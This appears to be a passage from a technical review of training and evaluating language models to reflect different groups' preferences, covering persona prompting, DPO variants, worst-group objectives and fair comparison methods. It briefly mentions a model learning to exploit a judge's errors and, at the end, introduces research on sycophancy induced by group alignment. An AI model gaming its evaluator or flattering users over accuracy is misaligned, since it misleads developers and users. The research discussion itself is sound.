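Even the better labels may have little to do with perspective. All the models tended to exaggerate how harmful posts were, and the personas with the best results, including "white", "atheist" and "not lonely", flagged fewer posts. Making a model less severe would improve its score even if it reflected the views of white people or atheists no better than before. The dataset also doesn't record who the human annotators were, so it can't be used to check whether a persona matched its group.

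To test that, Yang and colleagues used two other datasets, one on commonsense reasoning and one of film reviews. Annotators from six groups, defined by age and ethnicity, had labelled the texts and marked the words that supported their labels. Giving a model the matching persona produced no significant improvement for any group. The labels were mostly the same across the 12 personas, with a Krippendorff's α of at least 0.84. The persona prompts didn't capture whatever differences there were between the groups, though people may not differ much by age or ethnicity on these tasks.

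The personas did change how the models wrote. One model, given the persona of someone with no formal education, wrote "I ain't never been to school much" before judging a post. That sounds like a different person, but a developer can't learn from it how people without formal education judge hate speech.

Richer profiles may work better than single demographic labels. *GRAVITY* (Dey, Rosa and colleagues, 2025) generates whole preference pairs from profiles of users' interests, values, beliefs and personality. The paper tests the method by writing book descriptions for 400 Amazon users and compares results across the United States, Brazil, Japan and India. Training on these pairs gave preference gains more than 4% higher than those from alternatives such as putting the profile in the prompt or generating pairs more simply. In user studies, people preferred the resulting descriptions more than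 86% of the time.

That is direct evidence that people liked the output. However, an interest in history is a much better guide to which book description someone will like than country or age is to how they will judge an answer about car-free streets. Participants in the user studies also judged finished descriptions, so the studies don't show how often the answer marked as chosen in a synthetic pair was the one a user would have picked.

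### When a reason is only a stereotype that fits

A reason that a model invents from someone's demographics may be a stereotype that happens to agree with the label. The procedure in PALMs has this risk because the model is given the person's choice before it writes the reason. Among the second group of residents, 80% chose B and 20% chose A. If two of them had identical profiles but chose differently, the model would explain both choices from the same profile. When a profile can be used to explain either choice, the explanation gives the developer no information about why the person chose as they did.

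Stereotypes can also point the wrong way, as common assumptions about former prisoners' views of the police would have done in the traffic-stop study.

Dey, Joshi and colleagues defend their method by saying that the reasons are plausible explanations, not accounts of what a person was actually thinking. A false reason could still help training if it helped the model learn which features of an answer people in a country tend to like. The PRISM results suggest that something like this may have happened.

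The gains therefore support using machine-written reasons to predict choices, as long as the developer tests those predictions on people. They don't support presenting the reasons as the group's own or using them to write the group's criteria. The quality check doesn't justify those uses either. Two people who knew the theories each rated 600 reasons on how well they applied a theory or, for generic reasons, reflected the profile, so a well-written stereotype could get full marks.

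Members of the groups could settle much of the dispute, and annotators for Community Alignment have already explained many of their choices in writing. A developer could mark the points in those explanations and in the machine-written reasons for the same choices, then measure the overlap with F1, as Golazizian and colleagues did. For comparison, the developer should also generate reasons for the same choices using other annotators' profiles. If the correct profile gives no more overlap than another annotator's, the demographic details have not brought the machine-written reasons closer to the annotator's own.

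Testing generated reasons on other members of the group, with the recorded choice hidden, would be better than asking annotators whether a reason is theirs, since most of Wu's participants justified choices they hadn't made. The developer would show these members the two answers, with one generated reason for each, and ask which reason better describes how someone in their group would judge. If they pick the reason for the actual choice about half the time, the reasons are equally convincing for either label. With 400 independent judgements, the standard error would be 2.5 percentage points, small enough to detect a modest preference.

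A third check would show whether the gain in training comes from the group-specific content of the reasons. The developer would train models on the same pairs with three kinds of reasons, all of similar length: the annotators' own, reasons generated from the correct profiles, and reasons generated from shuffled profiles. Each model would predict choices by group members who had supplied no training data. If shuffled profiles worked as well as correct ones, the benefit would have come from the extra text or general explanations of the answers. If the annotators' own reasons worked much better, they would be worth the cost of collecting.

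The developer should report these predictions separately for people who disagree with most of their group. A model that always predicts B for the second group of residents is right 80% of the time but wrong about every resident who chose A.

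## Dividing data among groups and training on it

A developer with preference pairs from several groups can train a separate model for each group, one model that takes the group's name as input, or one model that answers everyone the same way.

| Approach | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model per group | Enough pairs from every group to train a model | Small groups get poor models, and each model has to relearn what the groups share |
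| One conditioned model | The group's name during training and use, and pairs on which groups disagree | The model ignores the name |
| One model for everyone | Group labels during training, if the developer wants to protect small groups | No single answer suits groups that want opposite things |

PALMs had more than 90,000 pairs for each of its separate country models. Few developers will get that many from residents who cannot walk far. The traffic-stop study instead trained one model on data from all 27 of its annotators, conditioning it on descriptions of them. A system that won't know who is asking needs a single model for everyone. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, say that one model may also be preferable where a widely accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual tastes.

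### When a conditioned model ignores the group

Training teaches a conditioned model to use the group's name only if this lowers its loss. In the car-free streets example, the first group chose A in 90% of comparisons and the second in 20%. With equal numbers of comparisons from each group, the lowest average loss a model can reach is 0.69 without using the name and 0.41 using it. If only one pair in twenty divides the groups like this and they agree on the rest, the difference shrinks to about 0.014 per pair. Training may then improve the model's handling of length and tone long before it learns anything about the groups.

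A group's name is more useful to the model when the training data contains more pairs on which the groups disagree, especially when both groups have judged the same two answers. To check whether the model uses the name, the developer can swap the groups' names on held-out pairs. If accuracy stays the same on the pairs where the groups disagree, conditioning on the name has had no effect.

### Average loss and worst-group loss

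Let $\mathcal{L}_g$ be the DPO loss on pairs from group $g$, which supplied $N_g$ of the $N$ pairs. Ordinary training minimises the average loss. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimise the loss of whichever group the model serves worst:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{avg}}(\pi)=\sum_{g}\frac{N_g}{N}\,\mathcal{L}_g(\pi) \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{worst}}(\pi)=\max_{g}\,\mathcal{L}_g(\pi)$$

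Suppose nine in ten comparisons come from the first group of residents. The two objectives then select very different models:

| Model | Predicted chance of choosing A | First group's loss | Second group's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average loss, no group name | 83% | 0.34 | 1.45 | 0.46 |
| Lowest worst-group loss, no group name | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Conditioned on the group | 90% or 20% | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

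The worst-group objective halves the second group's loss by making the model assign equal probabilities to A and B. But the model then predicts no one's choice better than chance.

To train with this objective, Ramesh and colleagues give each group a weight $\alpha_g$, with the weights adding up to one, and rewrite the problem as

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\alpha}\sum_g \alpha_g\,\mathcal{L}_g(\pi)$$

Each training step draws a pair at random and raises its group's weight, by more when the loss on the pair is high. The increase also includes a factor of $N/N_g$, because pairs from small groups are drawn less often. The algorithm rescales the weights to sum to one, then updates the model in proportion to the group's new weight. In the example without group names, the weights settle at about 43% for the first group and 57% for the second, although the second supplied only 10% of the data.

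Ramesh and colleagues also put the group's name in the prompt, so their method combines conditioning with worst-group training. On opinion data from different countries, it improved results for the worst-served groups and narrowed the differences in loss between groups. They call the method GRPO, but it is unrelated to group relative policy optimisation, which has the same initials.

They acknowledge that the objective can be too cautious and reduce average performance. The objective would also keep favouring the second group after the model had learned everything it could about them. In the table, even an ideal conditioned model has a higher loss for that group, because its members split 80 to 20 and the first group's split 90 to 10. A developer could instead compare each group's loss with that of a separate model for the group, and prioritise the group with the largest shortfall.

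Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply the same egalitarian idea to reward models. Their method doesn't need group labels. An expectation-maximisation algorithm alternates between estimating which reward model best explains each person's choices and refitting the reward models to those estimates. The language model is then trained to make the lowest group's expected reward as high as possible. With $r_u$ as group $u$'s reward and the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model, the aim is

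$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Shirali and colleagues object that comparisons can't show which group has the lowest reward. Because choices depend only on score gaps, adding a constant to all of one group's scores leaves its choices unchanged. Suppose the first group scores A at 2.20 and B at 0, and the second scores A at 0 and B at 1.39. Each answer's lowest score is 0, so they tie. If we add 1 to both of the second group's scores, A's lowest score becomes 1 and A wins. If we add 1 to the first group's scores instead, B wins, yet the data fit all three sets of scores equally well.

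Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards avoids this problem, and they recommend the plain average. In the example, the average favours A whatever constant we add. Worst-group loss also avoids the problem, because it depends only on differences between scores. Shirali and colleagues accept that the choice is partly political, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

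### What a single reward cannot represent

The formal argument against a single reward is that a mixture of Bradley-Terry models is not always a Bradley-Terry model. Suppose half the residents strongly favor closing streets. They give a score of 6 to A, which closes many streets; 3 to C, which closes a few; and 0 to B, which closes none. The other half have no preference and choose at random.

In the pooled data, A beats C in 73% of comparisons and C beats B in 73%. Under a single reward, the score gap between A and B is the sum of the A–C and C–B gaps, which implies that A beats B 88% of the time. The true figure is 75%, because half the residents still choose at random. No three scores can reproduce all three percentages, however much data the developer collects.

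Chakraborty and colleagues put a lower limit on the resulting error. If $\phi^*$ contains the parameters of the pooled reward and $\phi_u^*$ those of group $u$'s own reward, then

$$\|\phi^*-\phi_u^*\|\;\ge\;\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{4D}$$

Here $\eta(u)$ is the group's share of the feedback, $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive its preferences are, and $D$ caps the size of the numbers that represent an answer. If nine in ten comparisons come from the first group, $1-\eta(u)$ is 0.9 for the second group and 0.1 for the first, so the guaranteed error is nine times as large for the second. A related limit applies to the language model trained on the pooled reward.

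The same effect appeared in an experiment with film reviews. The majority wanted positive reviews of any length, while the minority wanted short reviews of any sentiment. A model trained on a single reward wrote very positive reviews but didn't keep them short, although a short positive review would have pleased both groups.

### What DPO learns from the mixture

DPO has no separate reward model, but it has the same problem. Shirali and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, DPO gives the largest increase in probability to the answers with the highest Borda scores, which also rank highest in a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled data. That ranking depends on which alternatives the developer included. In one of their examples with two equal groups, raising a third answer's share of the candidates from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. They also analysed 1,519 Pew Research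 Center survey questions, using scores estimated from the responses. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136.

A majority's slight preference can also outweigh a minority's strong objection. Suppose everyone scores one answer at 0.5, while 90% of people score another at 1 and the remaining 10% find it offensive and score it at −10. The first answer has the higher average reward, 0.5 against −0.1, but the second wins 56% of comparisons, so DPO favours it.

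A developer can't work out the average reward by collecting more anonymous comparisons. For example, if everyone's scores are multiplied by ten and enough indifferent people are added to make the original group a tenth of the population, the average stays the same. But the share of people choosing each response moves towards 50%. Knowing which judgements came from the same person helps, because the developer can then estimate how much people differ and partly correct DPO's loss.

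One representative from each group could also judge every pair. In the original streets example, both representatives choose A 18% of the time ($0.9\times0.2$) and both choose B 8% of the time ($0.1\times0.8$). The logarithm of 18/8 is 0.81, which equals the sum of the groups' score gaps, 2.20 and −1.39. A loss that uses only unanimous pairs can therefore learn the average reward, but here it discards 74% of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, any loss of this kind that reliably finds the best model must discard every pair on which the groups disagree.

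As a practical method, they suggest training a reward model for each group, averaging the scores, relabeling the pairs by the average, and then running DPO. This uses all the data but requires enough from each group to train its reward model. A developer who wants group-specific answers can skip the averaging and use each group's reward model to label that group's pairs.

### Modelling how strong preferences are

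Ordinary DPO uses the same $\beta$ for every comparison, which assumes that everyone responds to a difference between two answers with the same consistency. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, replace this constant with a distribution that the model learns during training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MixDPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\beta\sim p(\beta)}\,\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta r\big)\Big]$$

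$\Delta r$ is the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss. If $\Delta r$ is 2, the chance of choosing the favoured answer is 55% with a $\beta$ of 0.1 and 88% with a $\beta$ of 1. If both values of $\beta$ are equally likely, the model predicts the average of the two, 72%. The method needs no group labels.

Imai and colleagues tried two shapes for the distribution, log-normal and gamma, and compared them with DPO on two small models. GPT-4 Turbo judged each model's answers against those of its SFT version. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won:

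| Data | Model | DPO | Log-normal | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Pythia 2.8B | 51.1 | 59.6 | 62.3 |
| PRISM | Llama 3.2 1B | 65.0 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| Community Alignment | Pythia 2.8B | 35.9 | 41.2 | 47.6 |
| Community Alignment | Llama 3.2 1B | 70.7 | 70.8 | 67.5 |
| Anthropic HH | Pythia 2.8B | 69.3 | 71.7 | 58.2 |
| Anthropic HH | Llama 3.2 1B | 71.6 | 73.8 | 54.9 |

Anthropic HH, a set of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness from about 115 annotators, serves as the case with more uniform preferences. As Imai and colleagues expected, the spread of $\beta$ shrank quickly on this dataset and more slowly on PRISM and Community Alignment. But the gamma version lost 11 and 17 points on Anthropic HH, so it did not simply revert to ordinary DPO where preferences were uniform. The log-normal version is the safer choice, with smaller gains but no losses in the table.

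The headline gain of 11.2 points, for gamma on PRISM with Pythia, is also uncertain. For the same comparison, the paper's appendix reports 58.7% for DPO and 64.0% for gamma, a gain of only 5.3 points. In the appendix, a log-normal distribution that stayed fixed during training scored higher (63.5%) than one learned at the recommended rate (61.0%), so learning the distribution may not explain the improvement.

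MixDPO does not solve the problem of the two groups of residents. Every positive $\beta$ favours the same answer, so the model can represent people who prefer A strongly and people who prefer A weakly, but not people who prefer B. Imai and colleagues say that their method models disagreement about the strength of preferences, not about what makes an answer good. On PRISM, it widened the average gap in log-probability between chosen and rejected answers across groups defined by age, gender, education and employment. That average can also rise because the gap grows on pairs the model already ranked correctly.

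### Deciding whose judgements to collect next

All these methods work better with more human judgements, but most developers can pay for only a few. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, assume a language model labels most comparisons and people label the rest. Their method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), chooses which person to ask about which comparison.

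WAPA first estimates how wrong the machine-written label is likely to be. Let $\hat{p}$ be the labelling model's estimate that a person prefers the first answer, and $\hat{\mu}$ the average estimate from several stronger models. The expected squared error is

$$s=\hat{\mu}\,(1-\hat{p})^2+(1-\hat{\mu})\,\hat{p}^2$$

If the labelling model gives 80% and the stronger models average 30%, $s$ is 0.46. If they also give 80%, it is 0.16. WAPA then multiplies this error by two measures of priority:

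$$\text{priority}\;\propto\; s\times w_i\times(\hat{U}_i+\varepsilon)^{\rho-1}$$

The developer gives a higher weight $w_i$ to people it wants to favour. $\hat{U}_i$ estimates the current accuracy of person $i$'s labels, with 1 meaning perfect, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. When $\rho$ is below 1, people with less accurate labels get higher priority. With the main settings, $\rho=-5$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, someone with a $\hat{U}_i$ of 0.75 gets about twice the priority of someone with 0.90. After each selection, WAPA updates the selected person's $\hat{U}_i$ and chooses again.

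Ding and colleagues compared WAPA with random selection and four other methods. Entropy picks the pairs the labelling model is least certain about, and Reference Disagreement picks the pairs the stronger models differ on most. Active preference learning (APL) uses the certainty of the model's implied preferences. BAL-PM combines disagreement between models with variety in the prompts. When each method could obtain true labels for 20% of comparisons, WAPA produced the most accurate datasets.

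The researchers then trained models with DPO on four of the datasets. WAPA achieved 75–86% of the improvement that came from using all true labels instead of all machine-written ones, compared with 50–59% for BAL-PM and 40–49% for Entropy. But the whole improvement was small, and WAPA's lead over BAL-PM was only 0.3–0.5 percentage points in average accuracy, measured as one minus the squared error, and 0.7–1.3 points for the worst-served tenth of people.

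The choice of whom to favour affected the labels much more than the trained models. Doubling the weight of a chosen tenth of people, together with $\rho=-5$, made their labels 3.7–4.1 points more accurate. But models trained under four priority settings on two of the datasets differed by at most 0.13 points on any measure. Most of WAPA's benefit therefore seems to come from finding mistaken labels, whoever they belong to.

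These training experiments used synthetic personas with synthetic preferences. With real groups, WAPA may miss some mistakes, because it can detect one only if the stronger models disagree with the labelling model. Suppose the stronger models and the labelling model all estimate that a former prisoner has an 80% chance of preferring the answer that criticises the police, when the true chance is 20%. WAPA would estimate an error of 0.16, while the true expected error is 0.52. A developer should therefore spend part of the budget on randomly chosen pairs from each group, to catch stereotypes that all the models share.

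### When distinct preferences can be recovered

Collecting more judgements helps a group-specific model only if training can separate the differences between people from what they share. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, test this by splitting each person's reward into a common part and a personal part:

$$r_u(x,y)=e(x,y)^{\top}V\,(\bar{w}+\delta_u)$$

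A frozen reward model turns the prompt and answer into a vector, $e(x,y)$. The columns of $V$ are a few directions in that vector space, each representing something people might like or dislike. Everyone shares the weights $\bar{w}$, and $\delta_u$ is person $u$'s difference from them. Setting $\delta_u$ to zero gives everyone the same reward, so comparing accuracy with and without $\delta_u$ measures how much it contributes.

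To check that the method could find real differences, the researchers created 60 personas, each of which liked some qualities and disliked others. All of them judged answers from the same pool of 1,200. At least two personas disagreed about which answer was better in 37% of the distinct pairs. A single shared direction predicted 52% of new choices correctly, and each persona's own direction predicted 91%.

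The weights also had to allow opposite preferences. LoRe, an earlier method, permits only positive weights. With one direction, it scored 51% because it couldn't represent one persona liking what another disliked. Reward basis decomposition, which allows negative weights, scored 89%.

On real data, removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points for 200 English-language annotators from Community Alignment. Results were no better for annotators with more than 200 pairs each, or for new people whose personal weights the method learned from up to 50 pairs. Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable benefit on PRISM either.

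A shortage of data may not explain the PRISM result. The test data has a median of only 15 pairs per person, but that was enough to recover a strong, consistent disagreement when the researchers planted one in PRISM's pairs. They made half the people like a quality and the other half dislike it. With 15 pairs each, people's own directions predicted 88% of choices, against 57% for the shared direction. Real preferences may be weaker or less consistent. The personas were unusually easy to tell apart because the researchers had removed pairs on which a persona was nearly indifferent. The frozen reward model may also fail to represent the qualities on which real people differ.

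Groups may still differ despite these results. A group's members may share a preference that is too weak to detect in one person's choices but clear in the choices of fifty. Before training a conditioned model, a developer could fit one $\delta$ per group instead of per person, then use it to predict the choices of held-out members. If a group's own $\delta$ predicts those choices no better than another group's, adding the group's name to the prompt is unlikely to help, and the developer should first look for answers on which the groups disagree more.

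## Measuring alignment with each group and checking for side effects

After training a model on a group's preference pairs, a developer needs to check whether it reflects the group's judgement better than a model trained on standard pairs, and whether the training has changed anything else. Each of the usual measures omits something that matters to a group, so the developer needs several.

### What the usual measures show

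| Measure | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out choices | How often the model picks the answer a person picked | How strongly people felt, and whether the model has learned only the majority view |
| Mean absolute rating error | How many points the model's ratings are off by, on average | Whether the errors run in one direction |
| Agreement of reasons (F1) | Whether the model makes the points people made | Whether those points are true, or led to the judgement |
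| Distance between answer distributions | Whether the model's answers are spread like the group's | Whether the same people hold the views that go together |

Accuracy on held-out choices, the ones the developer kept out of training, is higher for a model that always predicts the majority's choice than for one that reproduces the group's split. In the second group of residents, 80% chose B, so a model that always predicts B is right 80% of the time. A model that picks B at random 80% of the time reproduces the split exactly, but it matches a randomly chosen member only 68% of the time ($0.8^2+0.2^2$).

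Rating error has a similar weakness. Suppose half of a group rates an answer 1 and the other half rates it 5. A model that always predicts 3, a rating nobody gave, is off by 2 points on average, the same as a model that always predicts 1.

Some groups' ratings are also easier to predict than others'. Golazizian and colleagues' model predicted ratings of officers more accurately for justice-system-impacted annotators than for police-affiliated ones, but the first group's ratings also varied less (a standard deviation of 0.63, compared with 1.00). A developer can account for this difference in variation by dividing the model's error for each group by the error from always guessing that group's median rating.

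When a question has several possible answers, the developer can compare the share of the group that gives each answer with the model's share. Two common distances are total variation and Wasserstein:

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{r}\big|P(r)-Q(r)\big| \qquad\qquad d_{\mathrm{W}}=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{r=1}^{K-1}\big|F_P(r)-F_Q(r)\big|$$

$P(r)$ is the share of the group that gives answer $r$, and $Q(r)$ is the model's share. For the Wasserstein distance, the $K$ answers must be ordered and equally spaced, and $F(r)$ is the share that gives answer $r$ or an earlier one. Both distances range from 0 (a perfect match) to 1.

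Suppose residents say how many streets the city should close, and two models each get 30% of the answers wrong:

| | None | A few | Many | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 60% | 20% | 20% | | |
| Model 1 | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Model 2 | 30% | 20% | 50% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Total variation is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. Wasserstein distance also counts how far those answers would have to move, so it shows that model 1 made a smaller mistake. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) uses Wasserstein distance for questions with ordered answers and total variation for the rest.

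The choice of distance can affect which method appears to work best. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) mainly used a distance that ignores order, then repeated their comparisons with Wasserstein distance and with a mixture suited to each question, and reached the same conclusions. Dey and colleagues averaged different kinds of measures for their country scores, which is less informative because the average can rise while one measure gets worse.

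### Matching each question but not the people

A model can match a group on each question separately and still produce a combination of views that nobody in the group holds. Suppose half of residents support both closing more streets and charging more for parking, and the other half oppose both. If the model answers yes to each question half the time, but its two answers are independent, then half the time it will support one policy and oppose the other, which no resident does.

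| | Yes to both | Yes to closures only | Yes to charges only | No to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Model | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The total variation distance is zero on either question alone but 0.5 over the four combinations of answers. Half of the model's simulated residents hold a pair of views that no real resident holds. A user who asked what this group thinks of the whole traffic plan could get one of those pairs as the answer.

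Williams and colleagues tested for a related failure. Most earlier studies compared only marginal distributions, meaning the spread of answers to each question on its own. The researchers used 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups, including Germans, women, older people and conservatives. They steered a small model, Phi-3-mini, either by persona prompting or by using OpinionGPT, an existing set of versions of the model fine-tuned on data from Reddit forums where members of each group answer questions. Each version answered every question 500 times.

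To measure how views go together, they calculated each group's average answer to every question with ordered answers, then computed the correlation between each pair of questions across the ten groups. If groups that care more about family also respect authority more, those two questions have a positive correlation. They then scored how closely the models' correlations matched the human ones, with 1 meaning the same pattern and 0 meaning no relationship.

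| | Average distance from human answers | Match of correlations between questions | Match of correlations between topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.198 | 0.090 | −0.018 |
| Persona prompting | 0.219 | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| Human averages, shuffled between groups | | −0.004 | 0.001 |
| One half of the respondents against the other | | 0.999 | 0.997 |

OpinionGPT came closer to people's answers on individual questions, but persona prompting better preserved the relationships between questions. Both fell far short of the level reached by two random halves of the human data. OpinionGPT often exaggerated the disagreement within a group, while persona prompting suppressed it. For each of 17 questions, the model with the liberal persona gave the same answer every time the researchers asked.

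These correlations compare groups, not individual people, so they don't directly test for the failure in the two-question example. Each correlation is also calculated from only ten averages. Williams and colleagues suggest a more direct test, in which the model answers a whole survey in sequence with its earlier answers in its input. The developer could then compare these simulated respondents with real ones.

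Reversing the order of the answer options also shifted the models' average answers by about a fifth of the scale. Williams and colleagues balanced this out by reversing the order in half of the samples, and a developer who tests a model on survey questions should do the same.

### Including one perspective and leaving out the others

When a model writes a full answer instead of choosing an option, it can include the points a group cares about but bury them among others. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (Kim and Kim, 2026) introduces PerspectiveBench, which tests whether models stay within the perspective a user asks for. Here a perspective is a way of explaining something, not a group's opinions. For example, a student might ask for only an economic explanation of Rome's fall and get military and religious causes too.

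Kim and Kim used a language model to extract facts from textbooks in physics, biology and history and link them into chains of explanation. The test's 1,024 questions have an average of 5.2 valid explanations each, of which 2.2 fit the requested perspective. A judge model checks which of these explanations appear in an answer. Precision, recall and an overall score like F1 work as they did for annotators' reasons, with explanations in place of rubric elements.

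| | Precision | Recall | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, question only | 39.6 | 68.6 | 46.3 |
| GPT-5, given the relevant facts | 48.8 | 78.8 | 56.1 |
| GPT-5, given the facts and told what to exclude | 52.3 | 80.4 | 58.2 |
| An answer that includes every valid explanation | 41.4 | 100 | 57.6 |

Given only the question, the ten models scored between 29.6 and 46.9 overall, all worse than an answer that included everything. Supplying the relevant facts helped, but about half of the explanations in GPT-5's answers still fell outside the request. GPT-5's precision was lower at a high reasoning setting (43.7) than at a low one (48.5). The models tested included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may be more selective.

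The strict scoring explains only part of this. An explanation counts only if the answer contains every link in the chain, which is hard for long chains. When Kim and Kim gave partial credit to three models, recall on long chains improved a lot, but precision remained between 43 and 54.

A model steered towards the second group of residents could fail in the same way. Its answer might explain how people who cannot walk far will reach their homes, then give equal space to cycling, clean air and trade for local shops. Recall would be high, but the answer would read like a general summary. To measure precision, the developer needs a list of points that don't belong in the answer. Members of the group should write this list, because they may want to hear the case for closing streets before an answer argues against it. Kim and Kim say that exclusion should follow what the user asked for, and they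 warn that it could also be used to suppress viewpoints.

### A fair comparison with standard collection

These measures can show whether group-specific pairs were worth collecting only if the developer also trains a model on standard pairs for comparison. A fair comparison has six requirements.

1. **The same material and training.** Both datasets should use the same prompts, candidate answers and number of pairs, and both models should have the same base model and training settings. If the two collection methods ask people different questions, the developer should assign annotators to them at random within each group.

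2. **The same information at test time.** If the group-specific model receives the group's name, the standard model should receive it too. Otherwise the name alone could explain the difference. A third model, trained on the group-specific pairs with the groups' names shuffled, shows whether the correct names matter.

3. **New people as well as new items.** The developer should hold out some annotators entirely, along with some prompts.

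4. **Separate results for each group.** Within each group, the developer should also separate pairs on which the groups disagree from pairs on which they agree.

5. **A reference level from the group itself.** This shows how well members predict one another.

6. **A verdict from the group.** Members who supplied no training data should compare the two models' finished answers without knowing which model wrote which.

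Standard pairs are cheaper than pairs with written reasons, so a developer deciding how to spend money should compare the datasets at equal cost as well as with equal numbers of pairs.

Holding out people and holding out items test different things:

| | Items used in training | New items |
|---|---|---|
| **People used in training** | Whether the model remembers their judgements | Whether it has learned their individual habits |
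| **New people** | Whether others in the group judge the same items alike | Whether it can represent the group on new material |

The traffic-stop study's test belongs in the top right cell, but anyone claiming that a model represents a group needs a result in the bottom right. All versions of the same question must go on the same side of the split between training and test data. Wu and colleagues did this with 2,088 survey questions asked in many countries, so that a method couldn't be trained on a question's French answers and then tested on its German ones.

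Their results also show why methods should be compared on more than one base model. Their own method averages several generated viewpoints for each demographic group and doesn't train on survey answers. They compared it with an earlier method that fine-tunes on real survey answers. On Mistral-7B, fine-tuning came closer to people's answers, with a distance of 0.217 against 0.292, but their own method came closer on the other three models. Across all four models, its distances ranged from 0.270 to 0.292, while those for fine-tuning ranged from 0.217 to 0.539.

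Measuring accuracy separately on pairs where groups disagree is important because these pairs can be rare. Suppose 55% of residents overall choose A for the car-free streets pair, and a standard model always predicts A. It is correct for 20% of the second group, while a model that has learned to predict B for that group is correct for 80%. If only one pair in twenty divides the groups like this, and the two models do equally well on the rest, that gain of 60 percentage points raises overall accuracy for the group by only 3 points.

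The developer can interpret these figures by comparing them with the group's internal agreement. To measure that agreement, the developer predicts that each held-out person will make the choice most other members made on the same pair. With enough members per pair, this prediction would be right 90% of the time for the first group of residents and 80% for the second. Suppose a model scores 82% for the first group and 78% for the second. Its score is higher for the first group, but it is 8 points below the majority prediction for that group and only 2 points below it for the second.

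A model that also knows people's individual profiles could do better than the majority, so the reference level isn't an upper limit. Calculating it also requires several members to judge the same pair, which many datasets don't provide.

### How much a score can vary by chance

If a model is right on a share $p$ of $n$ independent items, the usual 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

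An accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points when measured on 19 items and 4.5 points on 400. Nineteen is realistic for a small group. The two justice-system-impacted annotators in the traffic-stop study supplied 190 annotations, and a tenth of those is 19.

The formula assumes that the items are independent, but judgements from one person tend to resemble each other. If a model misunderstands someone's taste, it will get many of that person's choices wrong. When each person supplies $m$ judgements, a standard correction replaces $n$ with

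$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the model's successes on two judgements from the same person. Even a small correlation of 0.1 makes a big difference:

| Judgements | People | Equivalent independent judgements | Margin around 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | 400 | 4.5 points |
| 400 | 20 | 138 | 7.6 points |
| 400 | 2 | 19 | 21 points |

Collecting 200 judgements from each of two people therefore gives no more certainty about their group than collecting one from each of 19 people. A developer with a fixed budget should usually recruit more members and ask each for fewer judgements.

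Comparing two models on the same items is more efficient than testing them on different items, because items that both get right or both get wrong can't account for a difference between them. Suppose that, out of 400 independent items, the group-specific model alone is right on 50 and the standard model alone is right on 30. The group-specific model leads by 5 points, with a margin of error of about 4.4 points. If we had tested each model on a different set of 400 items and they had scored 70% and 65%, the lead would be the same but the margin of error would be 6.5 points, too wide to rule out chance.

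These margins account for variation from the choice of test items and people but not for random variation in training, so the developer should also train each model several times with different seeds.

### Why the data's judge needs a second opinion

When the same judge model labels the training pairs and scores the finished model, the score can overstate agreement with the group. Suppose the judge agrees with the group on 80% of choices, and the trained model agrees with the judge on 90%. The developer would report 90% agreement, but if the two sets of errors are independent, the model agrees with the group only 74% of the time ($0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2$).

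A shared judge can also give the group-specific model an unfair advantage over one trained on people's labels, as it could have done for rubric pairs in the traffic-stop study. Golazizian and colleagues say that human annotators validated their judge, which makes large errors less likely, but a model can still learn to exploit any remaining errors.

Using a judge from another model family helps. Kim and Kim used Gemini 2.5 Pro both to build PerspectiveBench and to score answers. People who checked 220 of Gemini's scoring decisions agreed with 82.7% of them. GPT-5.6 Terra scored the same answers from three of the models, and its decisions matched Gemini's 82.3% of the time. Each check therefore found disagreement on more than one decision in six, which is a large share when the methods being compared differ by two or three points. Kim and Kim also acknowledge that models from different families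 may share biases.

A second judge model can show that a result doesn't depend on the quirks of the first. Group members should also score at least a sample of the answers, including some on which the two judges disagree, because only they can confirm that either judge's scores reflect their perspective.

### Side effects when nobody mentions a group

Training a model on a group's opinions could also change how it behaves on unrelated requests. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in sycophancy, a model's tendency to put pleasing or agreeing with users ahead of accuracy.

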